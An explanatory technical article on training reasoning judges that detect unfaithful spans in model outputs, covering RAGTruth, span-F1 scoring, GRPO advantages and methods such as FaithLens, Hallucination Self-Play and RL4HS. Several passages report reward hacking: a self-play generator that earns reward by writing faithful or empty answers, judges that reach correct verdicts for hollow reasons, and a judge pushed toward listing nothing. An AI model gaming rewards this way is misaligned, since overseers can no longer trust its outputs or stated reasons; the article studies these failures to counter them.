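# Detecting unfaithful spans in model outputs with generative reward models

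## The task, the data and the training method

Language models often write from a source, such as when they summarise a news story, answer a question from retrieved passages or turn a database record into prose. Sometimes the output contains statements that the source does not support. Faithfulness detection is the task of finding these statements automatically.

*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a language model wrote a short article about a Santa Barbara restaurant. The model worked from a structured record of the restaurant's opening hours, attributes (such as outdoor seating, free Wi-Fi and takeout) and three customer reviews. The article said the restaurant offered "takeout options, and catering services", but the record lists takeout and not catering. Su and colleagues gave the record and the article to a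 general-purpose model with seven billion parameters and asked it to list any unsupported passages. The model went through the record step by step, wrongly counted catering among its entries, and returned an empty list. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. After training, the model returned "catering services" as the unsupported passage.

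### Faithfulness, truth and reasoning

A response is faithful when its source text supports everything in it. Most papers call the unsupported parts hallucinations, a word that also covers ordinary factual errors. A summary that repeats a mistake in a news story is factually wrong but still faithful. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024), which introduced the dataset behind much of this research, labels text as hallucinated if the source does not mention it, even when it may be true. Its examples are a local officer's name that appears nowhere in the source and a baseless claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Such additions are labelled because language models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date, and because applications that supply a source text usually tell the model not to add facts of its own.

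AI researchers also use "faithfulness" to describe whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A detector can be good at finding unfaithful text even if its own reasoning is unfaithful in this sense. Su and colleagues call their trained model's reasoning faithful based on the restaurant case, but that reasoning is muddled. The output mentions a possible typing error or misinterpretation before listing the right two words, and the correct list doesn't prove that the model reached it through the reasoning it wrote.

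### Verdicts, spans and the form of the answer

A detector's coarsest output is a response-level verdict, which labels the whole response faithful or unfaithful. Some papers call this the case level or the sample level. A finer output is a list of unfaithful spans. *RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an unfaithful span as a segment of text that contradicts the source or contains fabricated content that the source does not support.

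An editor who has only the verdict knows that something in the restaurant article is wrong, but not which words. With the span, the editor can cut two words and keep the rest. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a benchmark that pools six span-labelled datasets, adds that spans can serve as a more precise training signal for reducing hallucinations. A span list also gives the verdict, since an empty list means "faithful" and any other list means "unfaithful".

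Granularity is one choice in building a detector. Another is the form of the output. A binary faithfulness classifier produces a score, for instance a probability that the source supports a sentence, and a cut-off turns the score into a label. A generative judge writes text, usually some reasoning and then a conclusion. It is easy to assume that classifiers give verdicts and generative judges give spans, but all four combinations exist:

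| | Output is a score | Output is generated text |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | AlignScore | LM vs LM |
| **Spans** | LettuceDetect | RL4HS |

AlignScore scores how well each sentence agrees with the source, then combines the scores into a verdict on the response. LettuceDetect labels every token (a word or piece of a word) as supported or not, and neighbouring flagged tokens form a span. In LM vs LM, one language model cross-examines another to find inconsistencies; Niu and colleagues tested it on verdicts only. Su and colleagues trained RL4HS on cases like the restaurant example. Some systems fill more than one cell. For example, *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative judge that gives both a verdict and a span list.

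When a paper compares two systems, the grid shows how they differ. RL4HS and AlignScore differ in two ways, so if RL4HS beats AlignScore, the cause could be the written reasoning, the training on spans, or both.

The judge outputs spans as text, but scoring requires their positions in the response. Su and colleagues therefore search the response for each listed segment and take the start and end of the match. If the judge paraphrases a passage instead of copying it, the search may find no match. They accept this minor problem because they want the judge to reason before it answers, and they see no clear way to build reasoning into a model that labels tokens one by one.

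### RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues collected responses in three tasks. For question answering, they used everyday questions from MS MARCO, a set of search queries, with three retrieved passages for each. For data-to-text writing, the task in the restaurant example, they used Yelp records of restaurants and nightlife venues, with up to three customer reviews each. For summarisation, they used news articles, some from the older CNN/Daily Mail collection and some recent. Six models responded to each of the 2,965 inputs, producing 17,790 responses. *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on another detection method, gives the usual split as 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing, with the test responses drawn from 150 inputs per task. Some later papers filter the data further. For example, Huang and colleagues drop responses marked as poor quality, which leaves 2,675 for testing.

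The annotators held degrees in English, communications or a related field. Two of them marked each response independently, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. They highlighted the exact unfaithful words and sorted them into four types, according to whether the text conflicts with the source or adds baseless information, and whether the fault is evident or subtle. One evident conflict is an answer about ultrasound scans that says the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, where the source says 24 to 30. The catering claim is a baseless addition, and these are much more common than conflicts. The marks are not perfect, and Huang and Lane find ambiguous boundaries and noisy labels in span datasets generally.

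Annotators found at least one unfaithful span in 43.1 percent of all responses, including 68.6 percent of the data-to-text articles and about 30 percent of the answers and summaries. Part of this difference comes from how models handle structured data. Many read an empty field as "no", for example, which Niu and colleagues count as unfaithful. Unfaithful words are rare in every task, though. Huang and Lane put them at 3.0 percent of the words in an average test summary, 4.0 percent in an article and 4.1 percent in an answer, so a span detector has to find a few words in a response of a hundred or more.

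The six models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023. The two OpenAI models produced only about a tenth of the responses with unfaithful text. A judge trained on RAGTruth therefore learns mostly to recognize errors by small open models of that period, and newer models may make different errors.

### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure because so little of the text is unfaithful. A detector that never flagged anything would be right on roughly 96 or 97 percent of words. Researchers instead use precision and recall, which they combine into an F1 score.

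For spans, we count characters. Let G be the set of character positions that the annotators marked and P the set that the detector marked. P ∩ G is the set of positions that both marked, and |X| is the number of positions in a set X.

precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|

recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|

span-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 40 characters of a response are unfaithful, the detector marks 60, and 30 characters are in both sets. Precision is 30/60 = 0.5, because half of the characters the detector marked are unfaithful. Recall is 30/40 = 0.75, because the detector found three quarters of the unfaithful text. Span-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so a detector cannot score well by marking everything or by marking only one word that it is confident is unfaithful.

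In the restaurant article, the annotated span, "catering services", is 17 characters long. A detector that marked "takeout options, and catering services" would cover 38 characters, including all 17 annotated ones. Its recall would be 1, its precision 17/38 and its span-F1 about 0.62. When the true span is short, marking even a few extra words lowers the score considerably. If a response is faithful and the detector marks nothing, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so anyone using span-F1 as a training reward has to choose a value for that case. Papers also differ in the unit they count. Huang and Lane, for instance, use tokens instead of characters.

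Verdicts are scored on whole responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unfaithful, recall is the share of unfaithful responses that the detector flags, and F1 combines them as before. Of the 2,675 test responses that Huang and colleagues keep, 943 contain marked text, so a baseline detector that flagged every response would have a precision of 35 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 52 percent.

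The effect is stronger on data-to-text. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find hallucinations in the 900 test articles and measured a precision of 64.3, a recall of 100 and an F1 of 78.3. Flagging every article would give the same three numbers, because the annotators had marked hallucinations in 579 of the 900, or 64.3 percent.

### From a score to a written judgement

The judges in this field descend from reward models, which developers use to score a language model's outputs during training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the standard design. It is a language model with a small extra layer on top that converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the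 other by minimising

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1. This is a scalar reward model. It is cheap to run, but its single number comes with no explanation.

A generative reward model writes its evaluation as text, and a program extracts the score from that text. Researchers first did this by prompting a strong model to compare two answers and name the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how they then moved from writing better prompts to fine-tuning models on examples of good judgements, and more recently to reinforcement learning. In faithfulness detection, the program extracts a verdict, a list of spans or both.

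*RLBFF* (2025) compares a generative model, which writes out its reasoning before answering yes or no, with a scalar model, which needs about as much computation as generating one token. The generative model was roughly a hundred times slower. That is a serious drawback for a judge that has to score many thousands of responses while another model trains.

It is less clear whether the extra computation improves judgements. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail scalar ones on the usual benchmarks, but according to *RRC* (2026), recent studies got better reward models by having the model reason before it states a preference. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *CE-RM* that their small generative model does better than others on several benchmarks, although they warn that earlier judges with impressive benchmark scores had proved much less useful in actual training. These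 findings concern general preferences, meaning which of two answers people like more. Faithfulness is a narrower question, and RAGTruth annotates every response for it.

### Imitation and verifiable rewards

The simplest way to use those annotations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given target outputs. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to output the marked spans when given the source and the response. The fine-tuned model reached a response-level F1 of 78.7 and a span-level F1 of 52.7, compared with 63.4 and 28.3 for a prompted GPT-4-turbo.

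SFT has two drawbacks for a judge that is meant to reason. It needs examples of reasoning, and RAGTruth has spans and short annotators' notes but no worked arguments. SFT's objective is also indirect, because it trains the model to predict each token of the target rather than to mark the right characters.

Reinforcement learning avoids both problems. The model can write any reasoning, and only its final answer is scored. That score can come from a verifiable reward, which applies a fixed rule to a known label without a second model's judgment. In mathematics the rule is usually very simple. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the standard version, which gives 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. A faithfulness judge can receive 1 for a verdict that agrees with the annotators, or its span-F1 against their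 marks. "Verifiable" describes only the rule, not the label. Unlike the answer to a sum, which anyone can check, the label on a restaurant article is two people's reading of it. If they missed an unfaithful span, the rule will consistently reward the judge for missing it too.

### GRPO

Su, Huang, Yu and their colleagues all train their judges with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect, and then compares each actual reward with the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It samples several outputs for the same input and compares each one with the group's average. If a group of G outputs earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

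Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + δ)

where std is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The original formula has no δ; Yu and colleagues include it. An output that scores above the group's mean has a positive advantage, and training makes its tokens more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely.

Every token in an output, including the reasoning, receives the same advantage. If the judge misreads the record in one step of its reasoning and still lists the right span, training reinforces the misreading along with the rest of the output.

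Two mechanisms keep the updates small. The method compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model generated the sample, and once that ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from a fixed reference copy. Su and colleagues sample 16 outputs per question, while DeepSeek sampled 64 for its mathematics model.

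To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the judge produces just four outputs for the restaurant article. One lists exactly the right span, one lists the longer span that includes the takeout options, and two list nothing. The table shows each output's advantage under a reward for the verdict alone and under a span-F1 reward.

| Spans listed | Verdict reward | Advantage | Span-F1 reward | Advantage |
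|---|---|---|---|---|
| "catering services" | 1 | +1.00 | 1.00 | +1.40 |
| "takeout options, and catering services" | 1 | +1.00 | 0.62 | +0.50 |
| none | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.95 |
| none | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.95 |

The verdict rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are plus and minus 1. For span-F1, the mean is 0.405 and the standard deviation is 0.426. The exact answer and the sloppy one get the same advantage under the verdict reward, but under span-F1 the exact answer gets nearly three times as much as the sloppy one. These standard deviations are calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by four. Some software divides by three, which shrinks the verdict advantages to plus and minus 0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

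Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, only the relative pattern of rewards within a group matters. Ignoring δ, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60 give the same advantages, although the best output is hardly better than the others. Doubling every reward in a group also leaves the advantages unchanged.

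Lambert notes that the division gives extra weight to inputs on which nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits it, but then the model learns less from hard inputs where only one output is right. With either version, the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. For example, if all four readings of the restaurant article had been empty, every advantage would be zero, and the judge would not learn from having missed the catering claim.

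## Training a judge on verdicts alone

The simplest verifiable reward for a judge is one point for the right verdict, whatever reasoning came before it. This reward doesn't require marked spans, so it also works with datasets that have only labels.

The drawback is that a judge can easily get a two-way question right by guessing. Suppose a judge reasons soundly about 60 percent of inputs and guesses on the rest. If half of the guesses are right, the judge earns a point on 80 percent of inputs, and a quarter of those points come from lucky guesses. If the answer were instead a whole number below 1,000, lucky guesses would account for less than 0.1 percent of the points. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* notes that people who train models on mathematics often drop true-or-false and multiple-choice questions for this reason, or rewrite them so that the model has to fill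 in the answer. A question about faithfulness can't be rewritten this way without asking the judge for more than a verdict.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. In the restaurant example, a judge that calls the article unfaithful because it misread the opening hours gets the same point as one that notices the catering claim. GRPO therefore reinforces the misreading too.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often judges gave a flawed critique when they correctly chose the better of two answers. The rate was 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a judge with seven billion parameters. Right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems. The test for judges was strict, because a critique counted as flawed if it did not match what a human annotator had written. A judge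 may have good reasons that the annotator left out. The judges' rates are also for general preferences, and the rates for faithfulness could be different.

### Rewarding explanations that help a weaker model

One response to this problem is to reward the judge's explanation as well. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this without asking people to write or grade explanations. Its judge, also called FaithLens, is a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. The judge reads a document and one claim, reasons step by step, writes a short explanation for the user and answers yes or no, but it does not list unfaithful spans.

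Si and colleagues started from 52,268 public pairs of documents and claims, many of them synthetic, with labels but no explanations. They kept 16,714 pairs for reinforcement learning. For the other 35,554, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, wrote the reasoning, an explanation and its own label. Three filters then reduced this set to 11,929 examples for supervised fine-tuning:

- **Label correctness.** They discarded an example if DeepSeek's label differed from the dataset's, which removed 14,258.
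- **Explanation quality.** They computed the untrained Llama model's perplexity on the correct label, a number that falls as the model gives the label a higher probability. If adding the explanation to the input did not lower it, they discarded the example. This removed 4,363.
- **Diversity.** They grouped the examples into ten clusters by meaning and took the most central example of each. A candidate stayed only if showing it to the Llama model lowered the perplexity of the correct label on at least five of these ten. This removed 5,004.

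The label filter removed 40 percent of the examples. DeepSeek scored 84.4 on the benchmarks that Si and colleagues later used for testing, so this much disagreement suggests that many training pairs were unusually hard or mislabelled. The filter cannot distinguish hard pairs from mislabelled ones. It also favours easy examples, so Si and colleagues added the diversity filter.

In the reinforcement learning stage, each output earns up to three points:

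reward = correctness + explanation + format

The correctness point is the verdict reward described above, and the judge earns the format point if its output has the right tags. For the explanation point, an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct receives the document, the claim and the judge's explanation, but not the judge's reasoning or answer. The judge earns the point if this weaker model reaches the correct label.

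The explanation point can give GRPO a training signal even when the verdicts are all the same. Si and colleagues sample seven outputs per claim. If a judge is right 90 percent of the time on some claim, the chance that all seven verdicts are right is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. In that case, a reward for the verdict alone would teach the judge nothing, but the explanations may still differ in whether they help the weaker model.

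The helper has to be weak because a strong model can ignore a poor explanation and work out the label from the document, so good and bad explanations earn the same point. When Si and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Think as the helper, the quality score of the explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5, and detection fell slightly, from 86.4 to 85.9. Qwen-2.5-7B, a different small model, also gave worse results as the helper than the judge's own base model.

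However, an explanation can pass this test without identifying the right error, because the weaker model is also choosing between only two labels. For example, "The article gets the opening hours wrong" would probably persuade it that the restaurant article is unfaithful, and a bare statement that the document does not support the claim might do the same. The reward therefore favours convincing explanations that point to the correct verdict, even if they don't identify the unsupported words.

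Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on cleaned versions of LLM-AggreFact and HoVer. LLM-AggreFact is a collection of eleven datasets that includes summaries, search-engine answers and part of RAGTruth. HoVer's claims can require evidence from as many as four Wikipedia articles. The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for unfaithful ones. FaithLens averaged 86.4 over the twelve datasets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck, the best of the older classifiers. On HoVer alone, FaithLens and GPT-5.2 tied at 82.9. Judging 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

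The lead over the large models is less certain than the cost saving, because Si and colleagues gave those models no worked examples in the main comparison. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.1 to 82.5 and that of OpenAI's o1 from 76.8 to 85.1. Si and colleagues did not report the same test for GPT-5.2.

Removing one component at a time showed what each part of the training contributed. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but only when the verdict was correct.

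| Version | Detection (macro-F1) | Explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.3 | 71.9 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| Without data filtering | 81.2 | 82.3 |

Reinforcement learning keeps most of its detection gain without the explanation reward. The verdict and format rewards raise the fine-tuned model's score from 82.6 to 85.7. Adding the explanation reward raises it by another 0.7, though its main benefit is to the explanations themselves. It improved the score on seven datasets, left one unchanged and lowered it on four, including the RAGTruth subset, where the score fell from 90.2 to 86.8.

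Three students also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples. They rated FaithLens's explanations more informative in 47 percent of cases and less informative in 12 percent, but more often preferred GPT-4o's for readability. Neither the students nor GPT-4.1 checked the explanations against human-marked spans, so these results do not measure how often FaithLens finds the right error.

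### Learning from invented errors

FaithLens learns from a fixed set of claims. As a judge improves, more of those claims become easy and more groups of outputs receive identical rewards, so less of the data is useful. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a generator that writes increasingly difficult answers containing unfaithful claims, which a detector learns to catch. Both start from the same small base model, and training alternates between them.

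The generator receives a question and several passages from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and an instruction to write a plausible but incorrect answer. The detector then judges the answer ten times. If it catches the error in a share s of those attempts, the generator's reward is

reward = 0 if s = 0, and 1 − s otherwise

An error that the detector catches once in ten attempts receives a reward of 0.9. Errors that it always or never catches receive zero, because the aim is to produce cases that are hard but still possible to learn from.

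The generator can exploit this reward by writing a faithful answer, which the detector will rarely flag. The generator then gets a high reward for an error that does not exist, and the answer enters the detector's training data labeled "unfaithful". Yang and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the answer omits the known correct answer to the question or names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages. The generator also learned to get the reward by refusing or writing something empty, so such answers lose a point.

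Without the checks, all 500 test answers earned a reward, but none of the ten that Yang and colleagues inspected by hand was unfaithful. With both the checks and the penalty for empty answers, nine of ten were unfaithful, but only 91 of the 500 earned a reward and could be used for training. Ten answers is a very small sample, and even there one label was wrong, because the label records only what the generator was supposed to do.

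The detector lists unfaithful spans, and its verdict is "unfaithful" whenever the list isn't empty, but Yang and colleagues reward only the binary verdict. They considered the span-F1 reward that Su and colleagues used, which needs correct spans for every invented error. Their data could not support it because a small generator struggles to write an unfaithful answer and also mark exactly which words are unfaithful.

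As a result, the detector earns full credit for listing any words at all from an unfaithful answer. Its spans may still improve, since Yu and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone raised their judge's span-F1 from 37.3 to 44.4. But Yang and colleagues report only response-level scores, so it is unclear whether self-play makes the spans better or worse.

One kind of detector, trained by supervised fine-tuning on RAGTruth, lists spans immediately, while a second kind reasons first. To get reasoning examples for the second kind, many attempts were sampled from the base model, and only those whose listed spans covered everything the annotators had marked were kept. The table gives response-level F1 on RAGTruth for detectors built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

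| Detector | Question answering | Summarisation | Data-to-text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, fine-tuned | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| No reasoning, one round of self-play | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Reasoning, fine-tuned | 68.0 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning on RAGTruth | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| Reasoning, three rounds of self-play | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |

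Self-play helps both detectors. The reasoning one nearly matches GPT-4o with reasoning, at 74.5, and improves most on data-to-text, although the invented errors all come from question answering. After three rounds, it is still well behind the detector that doesn't reason. However, the reasoning detector began with a small set of its own successful attempts, while the other learned directly from RAGTruth's annotations. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, only that a verdict reward and invented errors did not make up for the difference in starting points.

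On LLM-AggreFact, Yang and colleagues' detector, built on Qwen3-4B, rose from 82.5 after fine-tuning to 84.4 after two rounds, although its score on the RAGTruth subset fell from 93.5 to 88.1. FaithLens averages 86.8 on the same eleven datasets. (Yang and colleagues report its average as 86.4 because they include HoVer.) Their detector started from reasoning examples produced by the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whereas FaithLens learned from the reasoning and explanations of DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a much stronger model.

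Yang and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the changing generator by repeating the training with a generator that never improved. The average reached 83.3 after the first round, close to the 83.8 from normal self-play, but fell to 73.6 after the second. They attribute the difference to the way the generator evolves in normal self-play. Once the detector catches nearly every genuine error, mislabelled answers may make up more of the groups in which rewards still differ, so the detector increasingly learns from labelling mistakes.

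### When almost every sentence is correct

Yang and colleagues trained their detector on a balanced mixture of faithful and unfaithful answers. Real answers are less evenly split, which can make a plain verdict reward harmful. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with their Thinking-supervised Reward Model, which judges answers to search queries sentence by sentence.

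Their model is meant to separate faithfulness from truth. It first predicts whether the retrieved documents support a sentence, then generates reasoning about what that implies, and finally predicts whether the sentence is factually correct. To create the training data, one group of annotators labelled faithfulness. A different group then checked correctness, using web searches and reference works where necessary, and wrote a short rationale. The dataset has 93,322 sentences from 8,648 answers, all in Chinese, and 86.86 percent of the sentences are correct.

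After supervised fine-tuning on these labels and rationales, Ma and colleagues applied GRPO with the reward

r = c + 0.5 f

where c scores the correctness label and f the faithfulness label. They also tried a version with c alone, and a version that added a bonus for recognising an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one. They measured the F1 on incorrect sentences and how often the model picked out the worst of several answers to the same query.

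Reinforcement learning on correctness alone made the model worse than supervised fine-tuning did, both at choosing the worst answer and in F1 on incorrect sentences. Adding the faithfulness reward improved the choice of the worst answer but not the F1. Only the version with the bonus beat supervised fine-tuning on both measures. Without the bonus, the F1 fell as training went on.

The imbalance explains much of this. A model that called every sentence correct would earn the correctness point 87 percent of the time. Suppose the evidence gives a sentence a probability q of being incorrect. With a plain reward of 1 for a right label, calling it incorrect earns q on average and calling it correct earns 1 − q, so the model should flag a sentence only when q is above 0.5. Now add a bonus b for catching an incorrect sentence and an equal penalty for missing one. Flagging then earns q(1 + b), and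 not flagging earns 1 − q − qb. Flagging is better whenever

q > 1 / (2 + 2b)

With b = 1, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.25. This encourages the model to flag sentences that are suspicious but probably faithful, which raises recall on the rare class but lowers precision somewhat.

Ma and colleagues give a further explanation. In mathematics, a model can discover many routes to an answer, but the step from faithfulness to correctness is usually short. They argue that forcing a model to explore with so little to discover can produce spurious reasoning that happens to end in the right label. This problem of lucky verdicts may explain why adding reinforcement learning to good human rationales did harm.

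The bonus helped only slightly. F1 on incorrect sentences rose from 0.338 to 0.345, and the rate of finding the worst answer rose from 0.364 to 0.369, or about one more of the 214 test queries. The rewarded labels concern truth as well as faithfulness, so the result may not carry over exactly to a judge that only compares a response with its source. But unfaithful sentences are also rare, and a judge that labels sentences one at a time has the same incentive to label them faithful.

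### Correct verdicts, worse reasons

The evidence so far does not show what happens to a judge's reasons as its verdicts improve. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, an ACL paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly for judges that choose the better of two answers. They use "deceptive alignment" to mean only that a judge reaches a correct verdict for incorrect reasons, although the term usually refers to a model that hides its goals during training.

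Their measure, rationale consistency, compares a judge's reasons with those of human experts. GPT-5 splits each expert's written rationale into separate points, leaving out vague ones. The judge lists its own reasons, and another language model matches the two lists. Each match receives a score between 0 and 1, and each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad remark can't count several times. For one example,

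rationale consistency = sum of match scores / number of human points

and the final figure is the average over all examples.

In one case from the benchmark, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second response, noting among other things that the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose the second response. But o3 checked the lengths and identified the missing name, matching three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini praised the second response's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" and matched none. Across the whole benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The best of the 19 models tested reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

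Training judges on verdicts alone made their reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained judges with GRPO and a reward of 1 for the correct choice, rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211. On a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, it fell from 0.239 to 0.168. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Careful checking had little effect on the reward, so the judges came to rely on easier cues that worked about as well.

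*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar effect in small question-answering models. When GRPO rewarded only the final answer, it also reinforced reasoning steps that the source did not support, as long as the answer was correct. Even without further training, judges can fit their reasons to irrelevant information. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges the same summaries with different labels of origin, some of them false, and found that the judges' explanations changed to suit the labels.

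Wang and colleagues address this by multiplying the verdict reward by a score for the judge's reasons, which is highest when the judge lists the experts' points and puts them first. The judge receives no reward if its verdict is wrong or if none of its reasons match the experts'. This raised rationale consistency to 0.372. It also improved the verdicts of a judge with 14 billion parameters, whose average score on two benchmarks was 82.9, compared with 76.8 when trained on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

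*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also found that rewarding a judge for matching human critiques improved its verdicts, and that this worked best when the judge received the reward only if its verdict was correct. Both results support checking the reasons alongside the verdict, though neither method shows that the written reasons produced the verdict. Both methods measure agreement with critiques that people have to write. RAGTruth's annotators have already done similar work for faithfulness by marking the words at fault, and a program can compare those marks with a judge's answer without a second language model to interpret them.

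## Rewarding overlap with the marked spans

Su and colleagues used the overlap with RAGTruth's marked spans as the reward for RL4HS, short for "reinforcement learning for hallucination span detection". They released the work in October 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. As far as they know, they were the first to use reinforcement learning to train a judge that finds unfaithful spans by reasoning.

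### The best of many attempts

Before training anything, Su and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps with this task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, two small general-purpose models, one prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by a list of unfaithful spans, and another that asked only for the list. They ran each prompt up to 100 times on every input and kept the list with the highest span-F1.

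With a single attempt, reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-7B averaged a span-F1 of 16.0 without reasoning and 16.2 with it, while the 14B version dropped slightly, from 29.4 to 27.3. But as the number of attempts grew, the best list with reasoning scored much higher than the best list without it, and the larger models showed the same pattern.

Picking the best list requires the annotators' marks, so this method can't detect errors in new text. It does indicate whether the model produces any good lists for reinforcement learning to reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a model that never produces a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar measure for mathematics and code, the share of problems that a model solves at least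 once in k attempts. It found that even before reinforcement learning, models produce correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B also produces good span lists already, though rarely, and training could make them more common.

The experiment is weaker evidence that reasoning itself helps the model find the errors. Outputs with reasoning are longer and probably vary more from one attempt to the next, so the best of several attempts would be better even if the average attempt were not.

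### From listed phrases to a reward

A program looks up each phrase the judge lists and collects the positions of the matching characters into one set, so a character in two listed phrases counts only once. This set is P in the span-F1 formula, and the annotators' marks form the set G.

"Catering services" occurs once in the restaurant article, so its position is clear. "Downtown Santa Barbara" occurs twice, so listing it doesn't show which one the judge means. Su and colleagues don't describe how they handle repeated phrases. Since a reworded phrase may earn nothing, the judge also learns to copy exactly.

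The reward is

reward = 1 if P and G are both empty, and span-F1 otherwise

The first case covers faithful responses that the judge leaves alone, where the span-F1 formula gives no value. If only one of the sets is empty, there is no overlap and the reward is 0. This leaves four possibilities:

| | Judge lists nothing | Judge lists something |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful response** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unfaithful response** | 0 | 0 to 1, depending on the overlap |

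Su and colleagues used GRPO with this reward to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they had no examples of reasoning to imitate.

### Why the judge learns to list nothing

A judge can earn the full reward much more easily on a faithful response, where an empty list is enough, than on an unfaithful one, where it must list exactly the right words. In *SOPO*, a later paper on the same task, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that a single extra token can cut span-F1 from 1.0 to 0.2 when the true span is short. For example, if the annotators marked only the "5" in "5 minutes" and the judge lists both words, only one of the nine characters it marked is right, so its span-F1 is 0.2. A judge that correctly flags a response as unfaithful but lists the wrong words gets zero, the same reward it would get for an empty list.

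An unsure judge therefore does better by staying silent. Let q be the probability that the response is unfaithful, and let f be the span-F1 that the judge can expect if it is. Listing spans earns q × f on average, and listing nothing earns 1 − q. Listing spans is better only when

q > 1 / (1 + f)

If the judge always finds the exact words, f is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If its span-F1 is typically 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, so it earns the most reward by ignoring some errors that it thinks are more likely than not.

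The same pressure appears in the GRPO advantages. Suppose the judge makes eight attempts at a faithful response and eight at an unfaithful one, and in each group four attempts list nothing. Of the other four attempts at the unfaithful response, one gives exactly the right list, one earns 0.5 and two list the wrong words.

| Response | Judge's output | Rewards | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
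| Faithful | Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1.00 |
| Faithful | Some spans | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.00 |
| Unfaithful | Nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.54 |
| Unfaithful | Some spans | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | +0.54 |

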